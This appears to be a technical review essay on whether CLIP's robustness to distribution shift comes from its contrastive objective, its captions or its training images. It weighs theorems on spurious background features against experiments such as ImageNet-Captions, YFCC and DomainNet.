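The theorems about cows and grass use linear encoders, and theories of nonlinear networks answer somewhat different questions. *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2024) analyses small networks with one layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Each image combines a signal, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, with random noise unrelated to the class. The second input, which stands for the text, has the same structure but independent noise and a signal at least 2.66 times as strong.

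The theorems compare image-text training with contrastive training on images alone, which pairs each image with a copy whose noise is slightly altered. Both bring the training loss close to zero, but the error on a downstream classification task stays well above zero after image-only training, while after image-text training it approaches zero as the problem grows. Early in training, the signal and the noise in the weights both grow exponentially. In image-only training, the noise grows faster, and the network memorises individual images. In image-text training, the stronger signal in the text speeds up learning of the image's signal, which then outgrows the noise. In a simulation with 100 training examples, image-text training reached nearly 100% accuracy on shifted test data, and image-only training stayed around 50%.

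This shows that a clear caption can help an image encoder find a weak feature. But the model has no spurious feature, because the noise is unrelated to the class. If grass always appeared with cows and the captions mentioned it, the grass would be part of the signal and the network would learn it too. Huang and colleagues also take mismatched pairs only from the other class, which requires labels and means that training never contrasts one cow with another.

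Other theoretical work doesn't separate core features from spurious ones either. According to Stuart and Wolf, Ren and Li (2023) assume a linear process for generating the data and show that mismatched pairs help keep the embedding from collapsing into a few dimensions. This could help the model retain weaker features, but it doesn't make the model give the animal more weight than the grass. Stuart and Wolf place a 2023 paper by Zixiang Chen and colleagues in a separate line of work on zero-shot transfer. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* goes beyond linear encoders and finds that, when training also optimises the temperature, the learned representation adapts to the number of dimensions needed to describe the data. That representation can still include the grass, as it can under the guarantee that Nakada and colleagues prove for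 the linear loss.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a supervised network can rely on a spurious feature without memorising training examples. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the core feature), and the third number is a spurious feature that agrees with the label in most examples. They train a two-layer ReLU network by gradient descent with fresh examples at every step, so it has no fixed training set to memorise.

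The network learns the third number first, because it predicts the label by itself while the first two are useful only in combination. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, the loss is small, so learning slows before the core feature has grown much. If the share of minority examples shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples. This happens even with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn the core feature without the spurious one. When the share of minority examples stays constant, there is preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature, but it doesn't forget the spurious one.

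In LaBonte and Muthukumar's example, the core feature determines the label exactly, so the true class probability doesn't depend on the spurious feature. The network still relies on that feature because training hasn't reached the optimum. Training with InfoNCE could also stop short of its optimum, and a caption that gave the first two numbers separately might make the core feature easier to learn. Their theorem covers neither possibility because they analyse only training on labels.

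## What captions must say for the theory to work

The gain from full captions in the linear model depends on details that real captions mostly leave out, so Xue and colleagues prove two further theorems about which details matter. They conclude that captions should describe the animal in detail, and that details of the grass make no difference. Other theoretical work implies that captions work better when they don't mention the grass.

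### Describing the cow and describing the grass

In the first theorem, every caption names the animal and the ground. With probability $\pi_{core}$ it also states how this particular animal differs from the average of its class, and otherwise it describes a typical one. The probability $\pi_{spu}$ does the same for the ground. If $\psi_{core}$ and $\psi_{spu}$ are 1 when the caption gives the detail and 0 when it doesn't, the two sides of a pair have the features

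$$\text{image: } (y+\zeta_1,\; a+\zeta_2), \qquad \text{caption: } (y+\psi_{core}\zeta_1,\; a+\psi_{spu}\zeta_2).$$

The weights in the zero-shot score are again average products of an image feature and a caption feature. For the cow prompt (1, 0), only two of them count:

$$E[(y+\zeta_1)(y+\psi_{core}\zeta_1)] = 1+\pi_{core}\sigma_{core}^2, \qquad E[(a+\zeta_2)(y+\psi_{core}\zeta_1)] = 2p-1.$$

The first is the animal's weight and the second is the background's. The probability $\pi_{spu}$ enters only the product of the image's ground with the caption's ground, which the prompt multiplies by zero. Accuracy on minority examples is therefore

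$$\Phi\left(\frac{2+\pi_{core}\sigma_{core}^2-2p}{\sqrt{(1+\pi_{core}\sigma_{core}^2)^2\sigma_{core}^2+(2p-1)^2\sigma_{spu}^2}}\right),$$

which rises with $\pi_{core}$ and doesn't depend on $\pi_{spu}$.

The published theorem has $\pi_{core}^2$ where this formula has $\pi_{core}$. The square appears to be a mistake, because the paper's appendix gives the covariance with $\pi_{core}$ unsquared. The square would be right if images also hid the animal's appearance, independently of the captions and as often as captions omit it. The two versions agree only when captions never or always describe the animal. The table uses $\sigma_{core}$ = 1, p close to 1 and a background that barely varies.

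| $\pi_{core}$ | Weight on animal : background | Minority accuracy | Minority accuracy, printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 1.5 : 1 | 63% | 58% |
| 1 | 2 : 1 | 69% | 69% |

Captions that describe half of the animals already bring 13 of the 19 points.

The result about the grass depends on the zero in the prompt. If the prompt instead represents the average cow in the training data, the background's weight becomes $(2p-1)(2+\pi_{spu}\sigma_{spu}^2)$, so describing the ground in captions reduces minority accuracy. The reduction is negligible for a background as uniform as the grass in the running example, but with $\sigma_{spu}$ = 0.5, describing the ground in every caption lowers minority accuracy from 62% to 59%.

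### Mentioning things that belong to other classes

The second theorem returns to the model with m pairs of classes, in which a photograph of a boat may also show a faint cow or camel. The caption always names the feature that defines the image's class, and it mentions each other feature with probability π. A distant cow behind a boat now adds to the animal's weight only if the caption mentions it, so that weight (multiplied by m, as before) is

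$$A_\pi = 1+\pi(m-1)\beta^2.$$

The ground's weight is still α. It comes from photographs of cows, and their captions always mention the cow. Putting $A_\pi$ into the earlier condition for a cow on sand, $A-\alpha^2 > \beta(A+\alpha^2)$, gives a threshold for π:

$$\tilde\pi = \frac{(1+\beta)\alpha^2-1+\beta}{(1-\beta)\beta^2(m-1)}.$$

If captions mention other features more often than this, accuracy on the true distribution is 100%. If they mention them less often, it is at most 50%, as it is with too few classes. (Strictly, the ceiling can be higher by $1/2^m$, the share of images that have a misleading background but happen to contain no competitor from another class.)

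For α = 10 and β = 1/3, the threshold is 1,791/(m − 1). With 3,583 pairs of classes, captions have to mention each feature half the time, but with 10,000 pairs, 18% of the time is enough.

Adding classes lowers the required rate but not the required number of mentions per caption. An average caption mentions π(m − 1) of the other classes' core features, and in this example that number must exceed 1,791. Xue and colleagues don't state a general requirement, but their threshold implies that for β = 1/3 the number must exceed 18α² − 9. This gives a threshold of 9 mentions for a spurious feature as strong as the core feature, 63 for one twice as strong, and 153 for one three times as strong.

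Only core features count towards this total. A caption that mentions the grass or the water changes entries of the covariance matrix that the prompt multiplies by zero. Under the theorem, mentioning more features therefore helps only when captions name animals and objects that are in the photograph but aren't its main subject.

Captions in existing datasets seem too short to reach the larger totals. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 13.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) for COCO captions and 169 for ShareGPT4V, which has 1.2 million images with long machine-written captions. A COCO caption is hardly long enough to name nine other things. A long caption might name a few dozen, which in this model would protect against spurious features up to about twice as strong as the core feature.

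### A test with coloured digits

Xue and colleagues test the first theorem on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits have a background in one of three shades of blue, and the rest have one of three shades of red. The proportions are reversed for the high digits. In the test images, each digit gets one of the six shades at random.

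The captions are simulated. Each is a list of 200 numbers with a little random noise added to all of them. The first number encodes the digit and the second encodes the colour. With probability $\pi_{core}$, the first number identifies the exact digit, and otherwise it is the average for the digit's group. With probability $\pi_{spu}$, the second number identifies the exact shade, and otherwise it identifies only blue or red. The image encoder is LeNet, a small convolutional network, and the loss is CLIP's, except that the embeddings are not scaled to unit length.

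When most captions identified the exact digit, the contrastive model was more accurate than a supervised LeNet on the randomly coloured images. Lowering $\pi_{core}$ substantially reduced the contrastive model's accuracy, while changing $\pi_{spu}$ had little effect. The supervised model was the most accurate on test images coloured like the training set, so the contrastive model wasn't more accurate in general.

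The experiment shows the theorem's pattern with the InfoNCE loss and a nonlinear image encoder, neither of which the proof covers. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the captions contain information that the labels lack. To match an image to a caption that identifies the digit, the model has to tell a 1 from a 3. Both are nearly always on blue, so it has to learn their shapes. The supervised model received only two labels. A supervised classifier trained on all ten digits would have needed to learn shapes for the same reason, but the experiment doesn't include one.

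### When leaving the grass out helps

Identifiability theory asks which of the hidden features behind a set of paired data training can recover at all. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, divide the hidden features into content, which is identical in an image and its caption, style, which can differ between them, and features that affect only one of the two. They make four main assumptions:

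- Smooth, invertible functions produce the images and captions from the hidden features, so no information about those features is lost.
- Content is the same on both sides of every pair.
- Every style feature has some chance of changing between the image and the caption.
- Style may depend on content, but features that affect only one side are independent of everything else.

Their analysis uses an idealised loss, which InfoNCE approaches when the number of mismatched captions is very large, the temperature is 1 and similarity is the negative squared distance between embeddings:

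$$E\lVert g_I(x_I)-g_T(x_T)\rVert-\tfrac12\big[H(g_I(x_I))+H(g_T(x_T))\big].$$

Here $g_I$ and $g_T$ are the encoders, and the entropy H measures how widely the embeddings spread out. The first term is zero only if every image has the same embedding as its caption. An embedding that varied with style would sometimes break this match, so the best encoders ignore style. The entropy terms favor encoders that keep everything else. Daunhawer and colleagues prove that the encoders then recover $\hat c = h(c)$, where c is the content and h is some invertible function. The embedding thus preserves all the content, possibly with its factors mixed together, and none of the style.

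What the theorem implies about the grass depends on the captions. If they always state both the animal and the ground exactly, both are content and the embedding keeps both, but the theorem doesn't show how much a cow prompt relies on the ground. If the captions are unreliable about the ground, it counts as style, and the encoder drops it even though cows usually appear on grass. If they never mention the ground, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that a feature found only in images is independent of the animal.

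*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) extends the theory to captions that leave features out (selection bias) or misstate them (perturbation bias). The features may depend on one another in any causal order. With unlimited data, encoders that minimise a similar idealised loss recover the features that neither bias affects. A model meant for many tasks therefore needs captions that cover as much as possible, while a model that has to work in new surroundings benefits from captions that omit or misstate the features that change with the surroundings.

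The two theories differ on what happens when the grass is removed from every caption. In the linear model, nothing changes, because the ground's weight comes from pairing grass in the image with "cow" in the caption. In the identifiability theory, the grass is also removed from the embedding.

The exact optimum of InfoNCE helps explain the difference. At that optimum, the score measures how much more common a caption is for an image than in general. If captions state each animal's appearance exactly and omit the ground, the ground adds no information about the caption beyond what the animal's appearance provides, so the best score does not depend on the ground. If captions state only the class, the ground helps predict them, because some cows look like camels. The table uses the two-feature model with $\sigma_{core}$ = 1, p = 0.99 and a background that barely varies.

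| What captions state | Minority accuracy, linear loss | Minority accuracy, InfoNCE optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Class only | 51% | 10% |
| Exact appearance of the animal, no ground | 69% | 84% |
| Exact appearance of the animal and the ground | 69% | 84% or 10%, depending on the prompt |

At the InfoNCE optimum, leaving the ground out of captions helps when they describe the animal precisely, because the prompt no longer has to describe a ground halfway between grass and sand. It doesn't help when the captions describe the animal only as a "cow". This agrees with the identifiability theorems, which require the image to determine the content, because in this model an image doesn't fully determine whether the animal is a cow.

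The ColoredCOCO experiment is weak evidence that captions should omit the spurious feature, since leaving out the background colour clearly helped the ViT-B/16 model but hardly helped the ResNet-50.

The two theories also differ on details that captions mention only sometimes. In the linear model, describing half the animals brings most of the benefit. Daunhawer and colleagues count any feature that might change between image and caption as style, which the ideal encoder discards. Web captions mention almost everything irregularly, so applying this definition strictly would leave very little content. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it predicts the direction of an effect better than its size.

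### How much detail real captions carry

*SuperCLIP* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searched 10 million captions from DataComp-1B, a large web collection, for pairs of objects and then for a further detail.

| Objects in the caption | Captions | Further detail | Captions that also give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, newspaper | 333 | real or statue | 6 |
| Bear, river | 219 | inside or outside | 2 |
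| Man, mirror | 1,216 | sitting or standing | 19 |
| Cat, car | 216 | orange or grey | 6 |
| Sign, road | 1,300 | yellow or orange | 59 |

The rates range from about 1% to 5%. They understate how often captions give a detail that applies, since not every cat is orange or grey, and captions can express the same detail in other words. But if $\pi_{core}$ were around 5%, the first theorem would give a minority accuracy of 52%, only two points higher than with captions that are just labels. On this evidence, ordinary web captions give far less detail than the full descriptions behind the 69% figure.

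There is evidence that the rate of mention also matters in trained models. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) confirms that CLIP-style models are biased towards objects, and relates the bias to what individual captions tend to mention. It attributes the bias to an information imbalance, in which images contain much more than their captions state. This fits the role of π in the theorems, although the bias is towards objects over attributes, and a spurious background can also consist of objects.

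Longer captions help only if the text encoder uses the extra text. CLIP's original text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or three to four sentences. Long-CLIP extends this limit by further training on long captions, but those captions usually open with a one-sentence summary. Lavoie and colleagues found that Long-CLIP's accuracy at matching images with long descriptions fell by 9.7% when they swapped the first and fourth sentences, and by 17.1% when they deleted the first. Putting the uninformative sentence "This is a photo." before a description also made all four CLIP-style models they tested worse at finding the right image.

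To address this, Lavoie and colleagues delete the summary from the training captions, sample from the remaining sentences and add padding at the start. The resulting model matches images and text better and depends less on sentence order. In terms of the theorems, captions can state a detail much more often than the encoder uses it. Lavoie and colleagues measure retrieval, though, and don't test whether using more of the caption reduces reliance on backgrounds.

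### Better accuracy or better robustness?

Most research on caption quality measures model accuracy. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) trains CLIP models on several datasets and tests how well their representations transfer to other tasks. It estimates how descriptive a caption is by using BLIP, a separate model, to score how well the caption matches its image. One image-caption pair from COCO, whose captions are descriptive, was worth about two pairs from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. More descriptive captions can make up for having less training data. But a model that transfers better may still lose just as much accuracy when the background changes.

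The results of Zhao and colleagues let us compare the two. They trained CLIP on DataComp-1B with its original web captions, with longer captions rewritten by a language model, or with a mixture of both. They also trained SuperCLIP, which adds a second loss for predicting which word pieces occur in the caption, using a linear layer on the image encoder and giving rare pieces more weight. The last column of the table gives each model's average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, for the smaller of the two model sizes.

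| Model | Captions | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | web | 60.6% | 47.5% |
| CLIP | rewritten | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| CLIP | 80% web, 20% rewritten | 59.4% | 46.3% |
| SuperCLIP | web | 63.7% | 52.4% |
| SuperCLIP | web for the contrastive loss, rewritten for the word loss | 63.6% | 53.4% |

Training only on rewritten captions lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 38 points. Three of the shifted sets have far fewer classes than ImageNet, which favours a weak model, so the small remaining gap between the two columns is not a sign of robustness. Training on the mixture lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in both columns, so a moderate share of richer captions gave no visible gain in robustness.

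The contrastive loss is probably only part of the reason CLIP did poorly with rewritten captions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to that loss, which they say makes little use of fine detail. Over 38 datasets, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 43.4% to 27.8% with rewritten captions, and adding the word loss raised it only to 31.4%. The size of the drop varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 19.7% on breeds of pets and from 75.1% to 9.1% on models of cars, but only from 93.3% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes such as cats and trucks. One likely reason is that the rewritten captions describe a beagle at length but call it a dog.

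Both theorems about captions rule this out by assuming that the caption always names the class. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses captions that can name an animal at any level, such as labrador, dog or animal. If the image embeddings are fixed and the contrastive loss is linear, the embedding of each name aligns with the average embedding of the images captioned with it, after subtracting the mean of all image embeddings. For a name that captions rarely use, that average is taken over few images. The result is also relevant to the clean prompt that Xue and colleagues assume, because if most images captioned "cow" show grass, both their average and the embedding of the word will include the grass.

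The best sign that long captions improve robustness comes from the two SuperCLIP rows. Using rewritten captions for the classification loss, which predicts words, left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged and raised the shifted average by about one point. In the larger model, ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.3 points and the shifted average rose by 0.3. These differences are small enough to be chance. If they are real, the gain came from the classification loss, since the contrastive loss in both rows used the same short web captions.

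## Experiments on the same images, and whether the theorems agree with them

If the contrastive objective or its captions made CLIP robust, a contrastive model should be more robust than a supervised model trained on the same images. Fang and colleagues ran this comparison and found little difference on most test sets. They therefore attribute CLIP's robustness to its training images and argue that language helps only indirectly, because captions let researchers train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

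### ImageNet-Captions

The comparison needs photographs with both class labels and text that people wrote for them. Fang and colleagues built such a dataset, ImageNet-Captions, from ImageNet, many of whose images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A 2011 release of ImageNet lists the web address of each image, and Flickr supplies the title, description and tags that the photographer posted. Of 14.2 million addresses, 642,147 belonged to Flickr photographs in the standard ImageNet classes. Fang and colleagues removed images outside the standard training set and those whose text contained profanity, which left 463,622 photographs, about 36% of that training set.

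The captions are ordinary Flickr text. One photograph of a drake has the title "Reflected Duck" and tags that include "lake", "water" and "bird". The median caption has 17 words, and about 90% of captions are in English. The class name appears in the title of 52% of images and in the full text of 94%.

Fang and colleagues trained CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and the same encoder with a linear classification layer on the labels. They repeated this on subsets of different sizes to compare the two methods' trends across a range of accuracies. They tested the models on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. On most of these, the contrastive models roughly followed the trend of the supervised ones, and neither kind was close to as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

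The contrastive model was also much less accurate. After training on all the photographs, it scored 31.5% on ImageNet, while the classifier scored 48.7%. The captions seem to be the reason, because the contrastive model reached 50.5% when Fang and colleagues replaced them with templates such as "A photo of a" plus the class name.

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) measured the ImageNet-Captions models again and also found no effective robustness. They then looked for human-recognisable concepts in the image embeddings and found that CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions encoded many, as robust CLIP models do. Learning from text can therefore enrich a model's representations without making it robust.

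### Changing the language, the prompts and the images

Fang and colleagues repeated the training with OpenAI's already trained text encoder, in case half a million captions were too few to teach a text encoder much. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 35.6%, or 38.3% if they kept the text encoder fixed, but effective robustness didn't improve. They also tried more than a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names on a trained CLIP model. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does.

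Their most informative control uses YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP trained on this set is more robust than ImageNet models. They started with an image encoder trained on the same photographs with SimCLR, which uses no text. To label the photographs, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million images whose captions matched exactly one class. They then fine-tuned the encoder on these labeled images as an ordinary classifier.

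| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models keep about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift. The second model never used a text encoder and learned from labels for only 11% of the images. This shows that a model can get CLIP's robustness from these photographs without contrasting images with captions. It doesn't rule out a benefit from contrastive training in general, because SimCLR still contrasts each image with all the others.

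Further evidence comes from experiments that keep the objective and change the images. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), who removed all drawings, paintings and other non-natural images from CLIP's training data. The model's performance under distribution shift fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. The number of images matters less than their type. Fang and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

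### Robust compared with what?

Effective robustness depends on the test set used as the reference, which for CLIP has nearly always been ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this choice can change which models look more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models mostly had higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models. With a reference set drawn from YFCC, the order reversed.

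A model tends to do worse on a reference set that doesn't match its training data. The trend then predicts too little for it under shift, and its actual accuracy looks like a surplus. Shi and colleagues correct for this by predicting shifted accuracy from both references together:

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big).$$

Here x and y are the accuracies on the two reference sets, logit is the log odds, expit turns log odds back into an accuracy, and the weights come from a regression over many models. Suppose both weights are ½ and b is zero.

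| Model (invented) | ImageNet | YFCC | Shifted set | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 70% | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Trained on YFCC | 40% | 70% | 55% | 55% |

With ImageNet accuracy as the only reference, the second model stands out because it does as well under distribution shift as a model that scores 30 points higher on ImageNet. The first model stands out if YFCC accuracy is the only reference, but neither does when both are used. In the real data, two references predicted shifted accuracy better than one, and using both shrank the advantage of CLIP-like models.

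This reduces the effect that all three explanations were meant to explain. But varied training images may still be useful. Good accuracy on web photographs may itself result from that variety, in which case the correction removes part of the benefit along with the bias. CLIP is still the better choice for someone who compares models by ImageNet accuracy and wants one that does well on sketches. Crabbé and colleagues keep ImageNet as their reference and note that most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust to shifts away from it.

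The ImageNet-Captions comparison largely avoids the problem, since both methods learn from the same photographs and ImageNet suits both as a reference.

### Experiments in which contrastive training does better

Xue and colleagues compared CLIP's loss with ordinary supervised training on COCO and on their subset of Conceptual Captions. They trained three-layer networks on top of OpenAI's frozen encoders, in eleven widths from 16 to 8,192 units, and compared accuracy on held-out images with average accuracy on the same six test sets as before. On both datasets, the contrastive models did better on the six test sets than the trend for supervised models with the same held-out accuracy. On Conceptual Captions, this was true with all four image encoders tested. Replacing the captions with class labels made the contrastive models less robust.

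However, the contrastive models were less accurate on the held-out images, so under distribution shift they were only about as accurate as the supervised models. In Taori and colleagues' terms, the contrastive models had effective robustness but little or no relative robustness. Xue and colleagues expect contrastive training to have a clearer advantage with larger datasets.

The design also makes the result hard to interpret. The frozen encoders had already learned from OpenAI's 400 million pairs, so the two methods share their training data only in the last stage. The experiment therefore resembles the older comparison between prompts and a linear probe on the same CLIP model. On Conceptual Captions, a computer program also produced the class labels. The supervised models learn that program's labeling patterns, which raises their accuracy on held-out images labeled by the same program but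 not on the ImageNet test sets. Contrastive models trained on the real captions would then lie above the trend even if both methods relied on backgrounds equally. The models trained with labels as captions have the same advantage on the held-out images, so this objection also applies to the result about rich captions.

Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP models and supervised classifiers from scratch. They supplemented ImageNet-Captions with images from DomainNet, which shows 345 classes as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. They then varied which styles and classes the training data contained, while keeping its size similar. They always tested the models on 15 classes in a style in which the models had never seen those classes. The table gives final accuracies, averaged over three runs, with CLIP first and the supervised classifier second.

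| Training images | Clip art | Paintings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 20.3%, 17.6% | 34.1%, 32.6% | 19.5%, 15.0% |
| All styles except the test style | 27.4%, 30.8% | 33.8%, 35.7% | 30.1%, 27.4% |
| Photographs, plus other classes in the test style | 17.1%, 13.2% | 31.4%, 25.1% | 19.2%, 12.0% |
| All styles, but not the 15 classes in the test style | 27.6%, 25.0% | 34.6%, 28.6% | 28.1%, 22.2% |

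Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP is slightly more robust. Their accuracies in the second row don't show this, since the supervised classifier led on four of the five styles, including infographics and quick drawings. For sketches, the choice of images mattered more than the choice of method. Adding the other styles to the photographs raised accuracy on sketches by about 11 points for CLIP and 12 for the classifier.

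The third row is the most relevant to spurious features. If training contains sketches of only some classes, then being a sketch is evidence for one of those classes, which misleads the model on sketches of other classes. Both methods learned this shortcut, but it hurt CLIP less. Compared with training on photographs alone, adding such images lowered CLIP's score by 0.3 to 3.2 points and the classifier's by 3.0 to 7.5.

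Kempf and colleagues suggest that rich captions may be the reason. But DomainNet has no captions, so they wrote templates such as "a sketch of a dog", half the time replacing the style with a general word like "image". The images that created the shortcut therefore came with little more than labels, and only the ImageNet-Captions photographs had real captions. The classifier was also trained on 895 classes, while CLIP's prompts covered only DomainNet's 345, which could favour CLIP if the classifier was allowed to predict classes outside those 345.

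Kempf and colleagues also cite *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) as evidence for the value of rich captions, but that paper studies a different kind of robustness. It measures how far a model favours classes that are common in its training data, using the correlation between a class's frequency and the number of images the model assigns to it. On ImageNet-Captions, CLIP favoured common classes less than a supervised model did, and more descriptive text reduced this preference further.

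The supervised baseline of Wen and colleagues is unusually close to CLIP, with the same image augmentation, embeddings scaled to length one and a learned temperature. CLIP was less biased than this baseline even when trained with only template captions. Wen and colleagues traced the difference to the number of classes compared at each training step. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains about 600 classes, while a classifier normally compares each image with all 1,000. When they trained the classifier on a random selection of classes at each step, its bias fell to about that of CLIP with template captions. A contrastive advantage can therefore be a side effect of batching that supervised training can reproduce.

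### Do these datasets meet the theorems' conditions?

A null result counts against a theorem only where the theorem's premises hold. Both of Xue and colleagues' mechanisms require informative captions, and the first requires captions that describe how one cow differs from another. ImageNet-Captions probably doesn't provide these. The caption "Reflected Duck" indicates where the duck is, and its tags describe the lake more than the bird. If the dataset's captions describe differences within a class as rarely as web captions do, the theory predicts almost no gain.

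The experiments with different parts of the text support this reading. Training on titles alone gave 26.2% accuracy on ImageNet, adding descriptions gave 27.8%, and adding tags gave 31.5%. The additional text names the class more often, which explains the higher accuracy even if the text doesn't describe the individual animal. It didn't make the models more robust at the same ImageNet accuracy. The model trained on titles scored 9.5% on ImageNet-R and 8.4% on ObjectNet. A model trained on the full text of 80% of the images was slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 27.1%, but scored 9.0% on ImageNet-R and 7.8% on ObjectNet.

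The second mechanism, feature sharing, needs many classes. The theorem for supervised learning limits accuracy to below 100% only if $(1+\alpha^2)(1-\beta)^2$ exceeds 12, where α is the strength of the spurious feature and β the strength of features borrowed from other classes. Combining this with the condition for contrastive training gives a minimum that Xue and colleagues don't state. Even at the most favourable β, about 0.36, the two theorems together guarantee an advantage only with more than 900 classes. COCO has 80 and the Conceptual Captions subset has 316, so the theorems don't predict the advantage that Xue and colleagues report on them. (An advantage may still exist, because the limit on supervised accuracy is only an upper bound.)

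ImageNet-Captions, with 999 classes, barely meets the condition. But at β = 1/3, each caption would have to mention about 460 core features of other classes, and the median caption has only 17 words.

For the theory to apply, the supervised models must also behave like its max-margin classifier, which fits every training image by memorising noise. Fang and colleagues trained their classifier for a limited time on randomly cropped images, with a penalty on its weights. Its last layer takes in 1,024 numbers per image, far fewer than the 463,622 training images, although the network below that layer could still have memorised many of them. The theorem's correlation is also hard to find in such data. With about 464 photographs per class and 99.95% agreement, only about one class in four would contain even one minority example.

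If the classifier wasn't in this regime, the theory gives no reason to expect it to be especially fragile. The YFCC experiment supports this. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned for a single pass through the labelled images because more training lowered accuracy. In one comparison, ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.1% after one pass to 30.4% after two and 27.1% after five. The model was therefore far from the end of training, which is what the max-margin theorem describes, and it was about as robust as CLIP. Xue and colleagues argue that adding a supervised classifier to a good representation makes it fragile, but it didn't in this experiment. In the linear model too, much of the gap between the methods came from the loss and its regularisation.

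### Which test sets break a correlation?

In the theorems, the cow looks the same at test time as in training, and only its background stops being informative. A pencil sketch of a cow also removes the animal's own colour and texture. A model can fail on the sketch without relying on any spurious feature, because it was never trained on drawings. In the mathematical model, a sketch would need a new matrix $D_I$ for turning features into pixels, and no theorem here covers that. ImageNet-R has the same problem. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure, so most correlations between animals and backgrounds presumably remain in it.

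Of the test sets, ObjectNet comes closest to the setting the theory describes, because it shows household objects against random backgrounds. It also varies their rotation and the viewpoint, so it doesn't isolate the effect of background. Fang and colleagues report figures for each test set, so readers can compare models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

| Model | Images used | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
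|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 20% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| CLIP, captions | 60% | 23.0% | 17.6% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Classifier | 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| CLIP, captions | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier | 100% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| CLIP, templates | 100% | 50.5% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |

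When trained on real captions, CLIP is about two points ahead on ObjectNet at equal ImageNet accuracy, and slightly behind on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and sketches. When trained on templates that contain only the class name, it falls behind on ObjectNet as well. Fang and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, but the theory of Xue and colleagues would lead one to expect CLIP to have an advantage on ObjectNet, where backgrounds are random, and to lose it when the captions are just labels. Prompts can't be the whole explanation for the advantage, because the model trained on templates uses them too.

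These results call for caution because each figure seems to come from a single training run. The template model is also far more accurate than the caption models, so its disadvantage could be specific to that range of accuracy. The advantage with captions doesn't grow with the amount of text, since the model trained on titles alone already has it. On equal data, the classifier is more accurate on ObjectNet, at 15.8% against 9.1%. Still, the claim that the two methods follow the same trend holds less well on the test set that matters most for spurious features.

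### What a proof can establish about CLIP

Xue and colleagues say they have proved that diverse images are not the only source of CLIP's robustness. Their proof shows only that the training method can help. Under some conditions, a contrastive learner does better on minority examples than another learner that sees images from the same distribution.

Fang and colleagues make a narrower claim about the datasets and models they measured. Their ImageNet-Captions results and the proof don't contradict each other, because the proof assumes linear encoders and complete captions, while the experiments used deep networks and incomplete captions.

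Neither the theorems nor the ImageNet-Captions result establishes what made OpenAI's CLIP robust. The theorems would explain it only if their conditions held in CLIP's 400 million training pairs, which OpenAI never released. The ImageNet-Captions result would explain it only if the lack of effect in half a million captions carried over to a dataset more than 800 times as large. The experiments on YFCC and those with non-natural images removed come closer to an explanation, because they concern training data that do make CLIP robust. They make the images the best-supported explanation, but they don't measure how much the objective might add at full scale.

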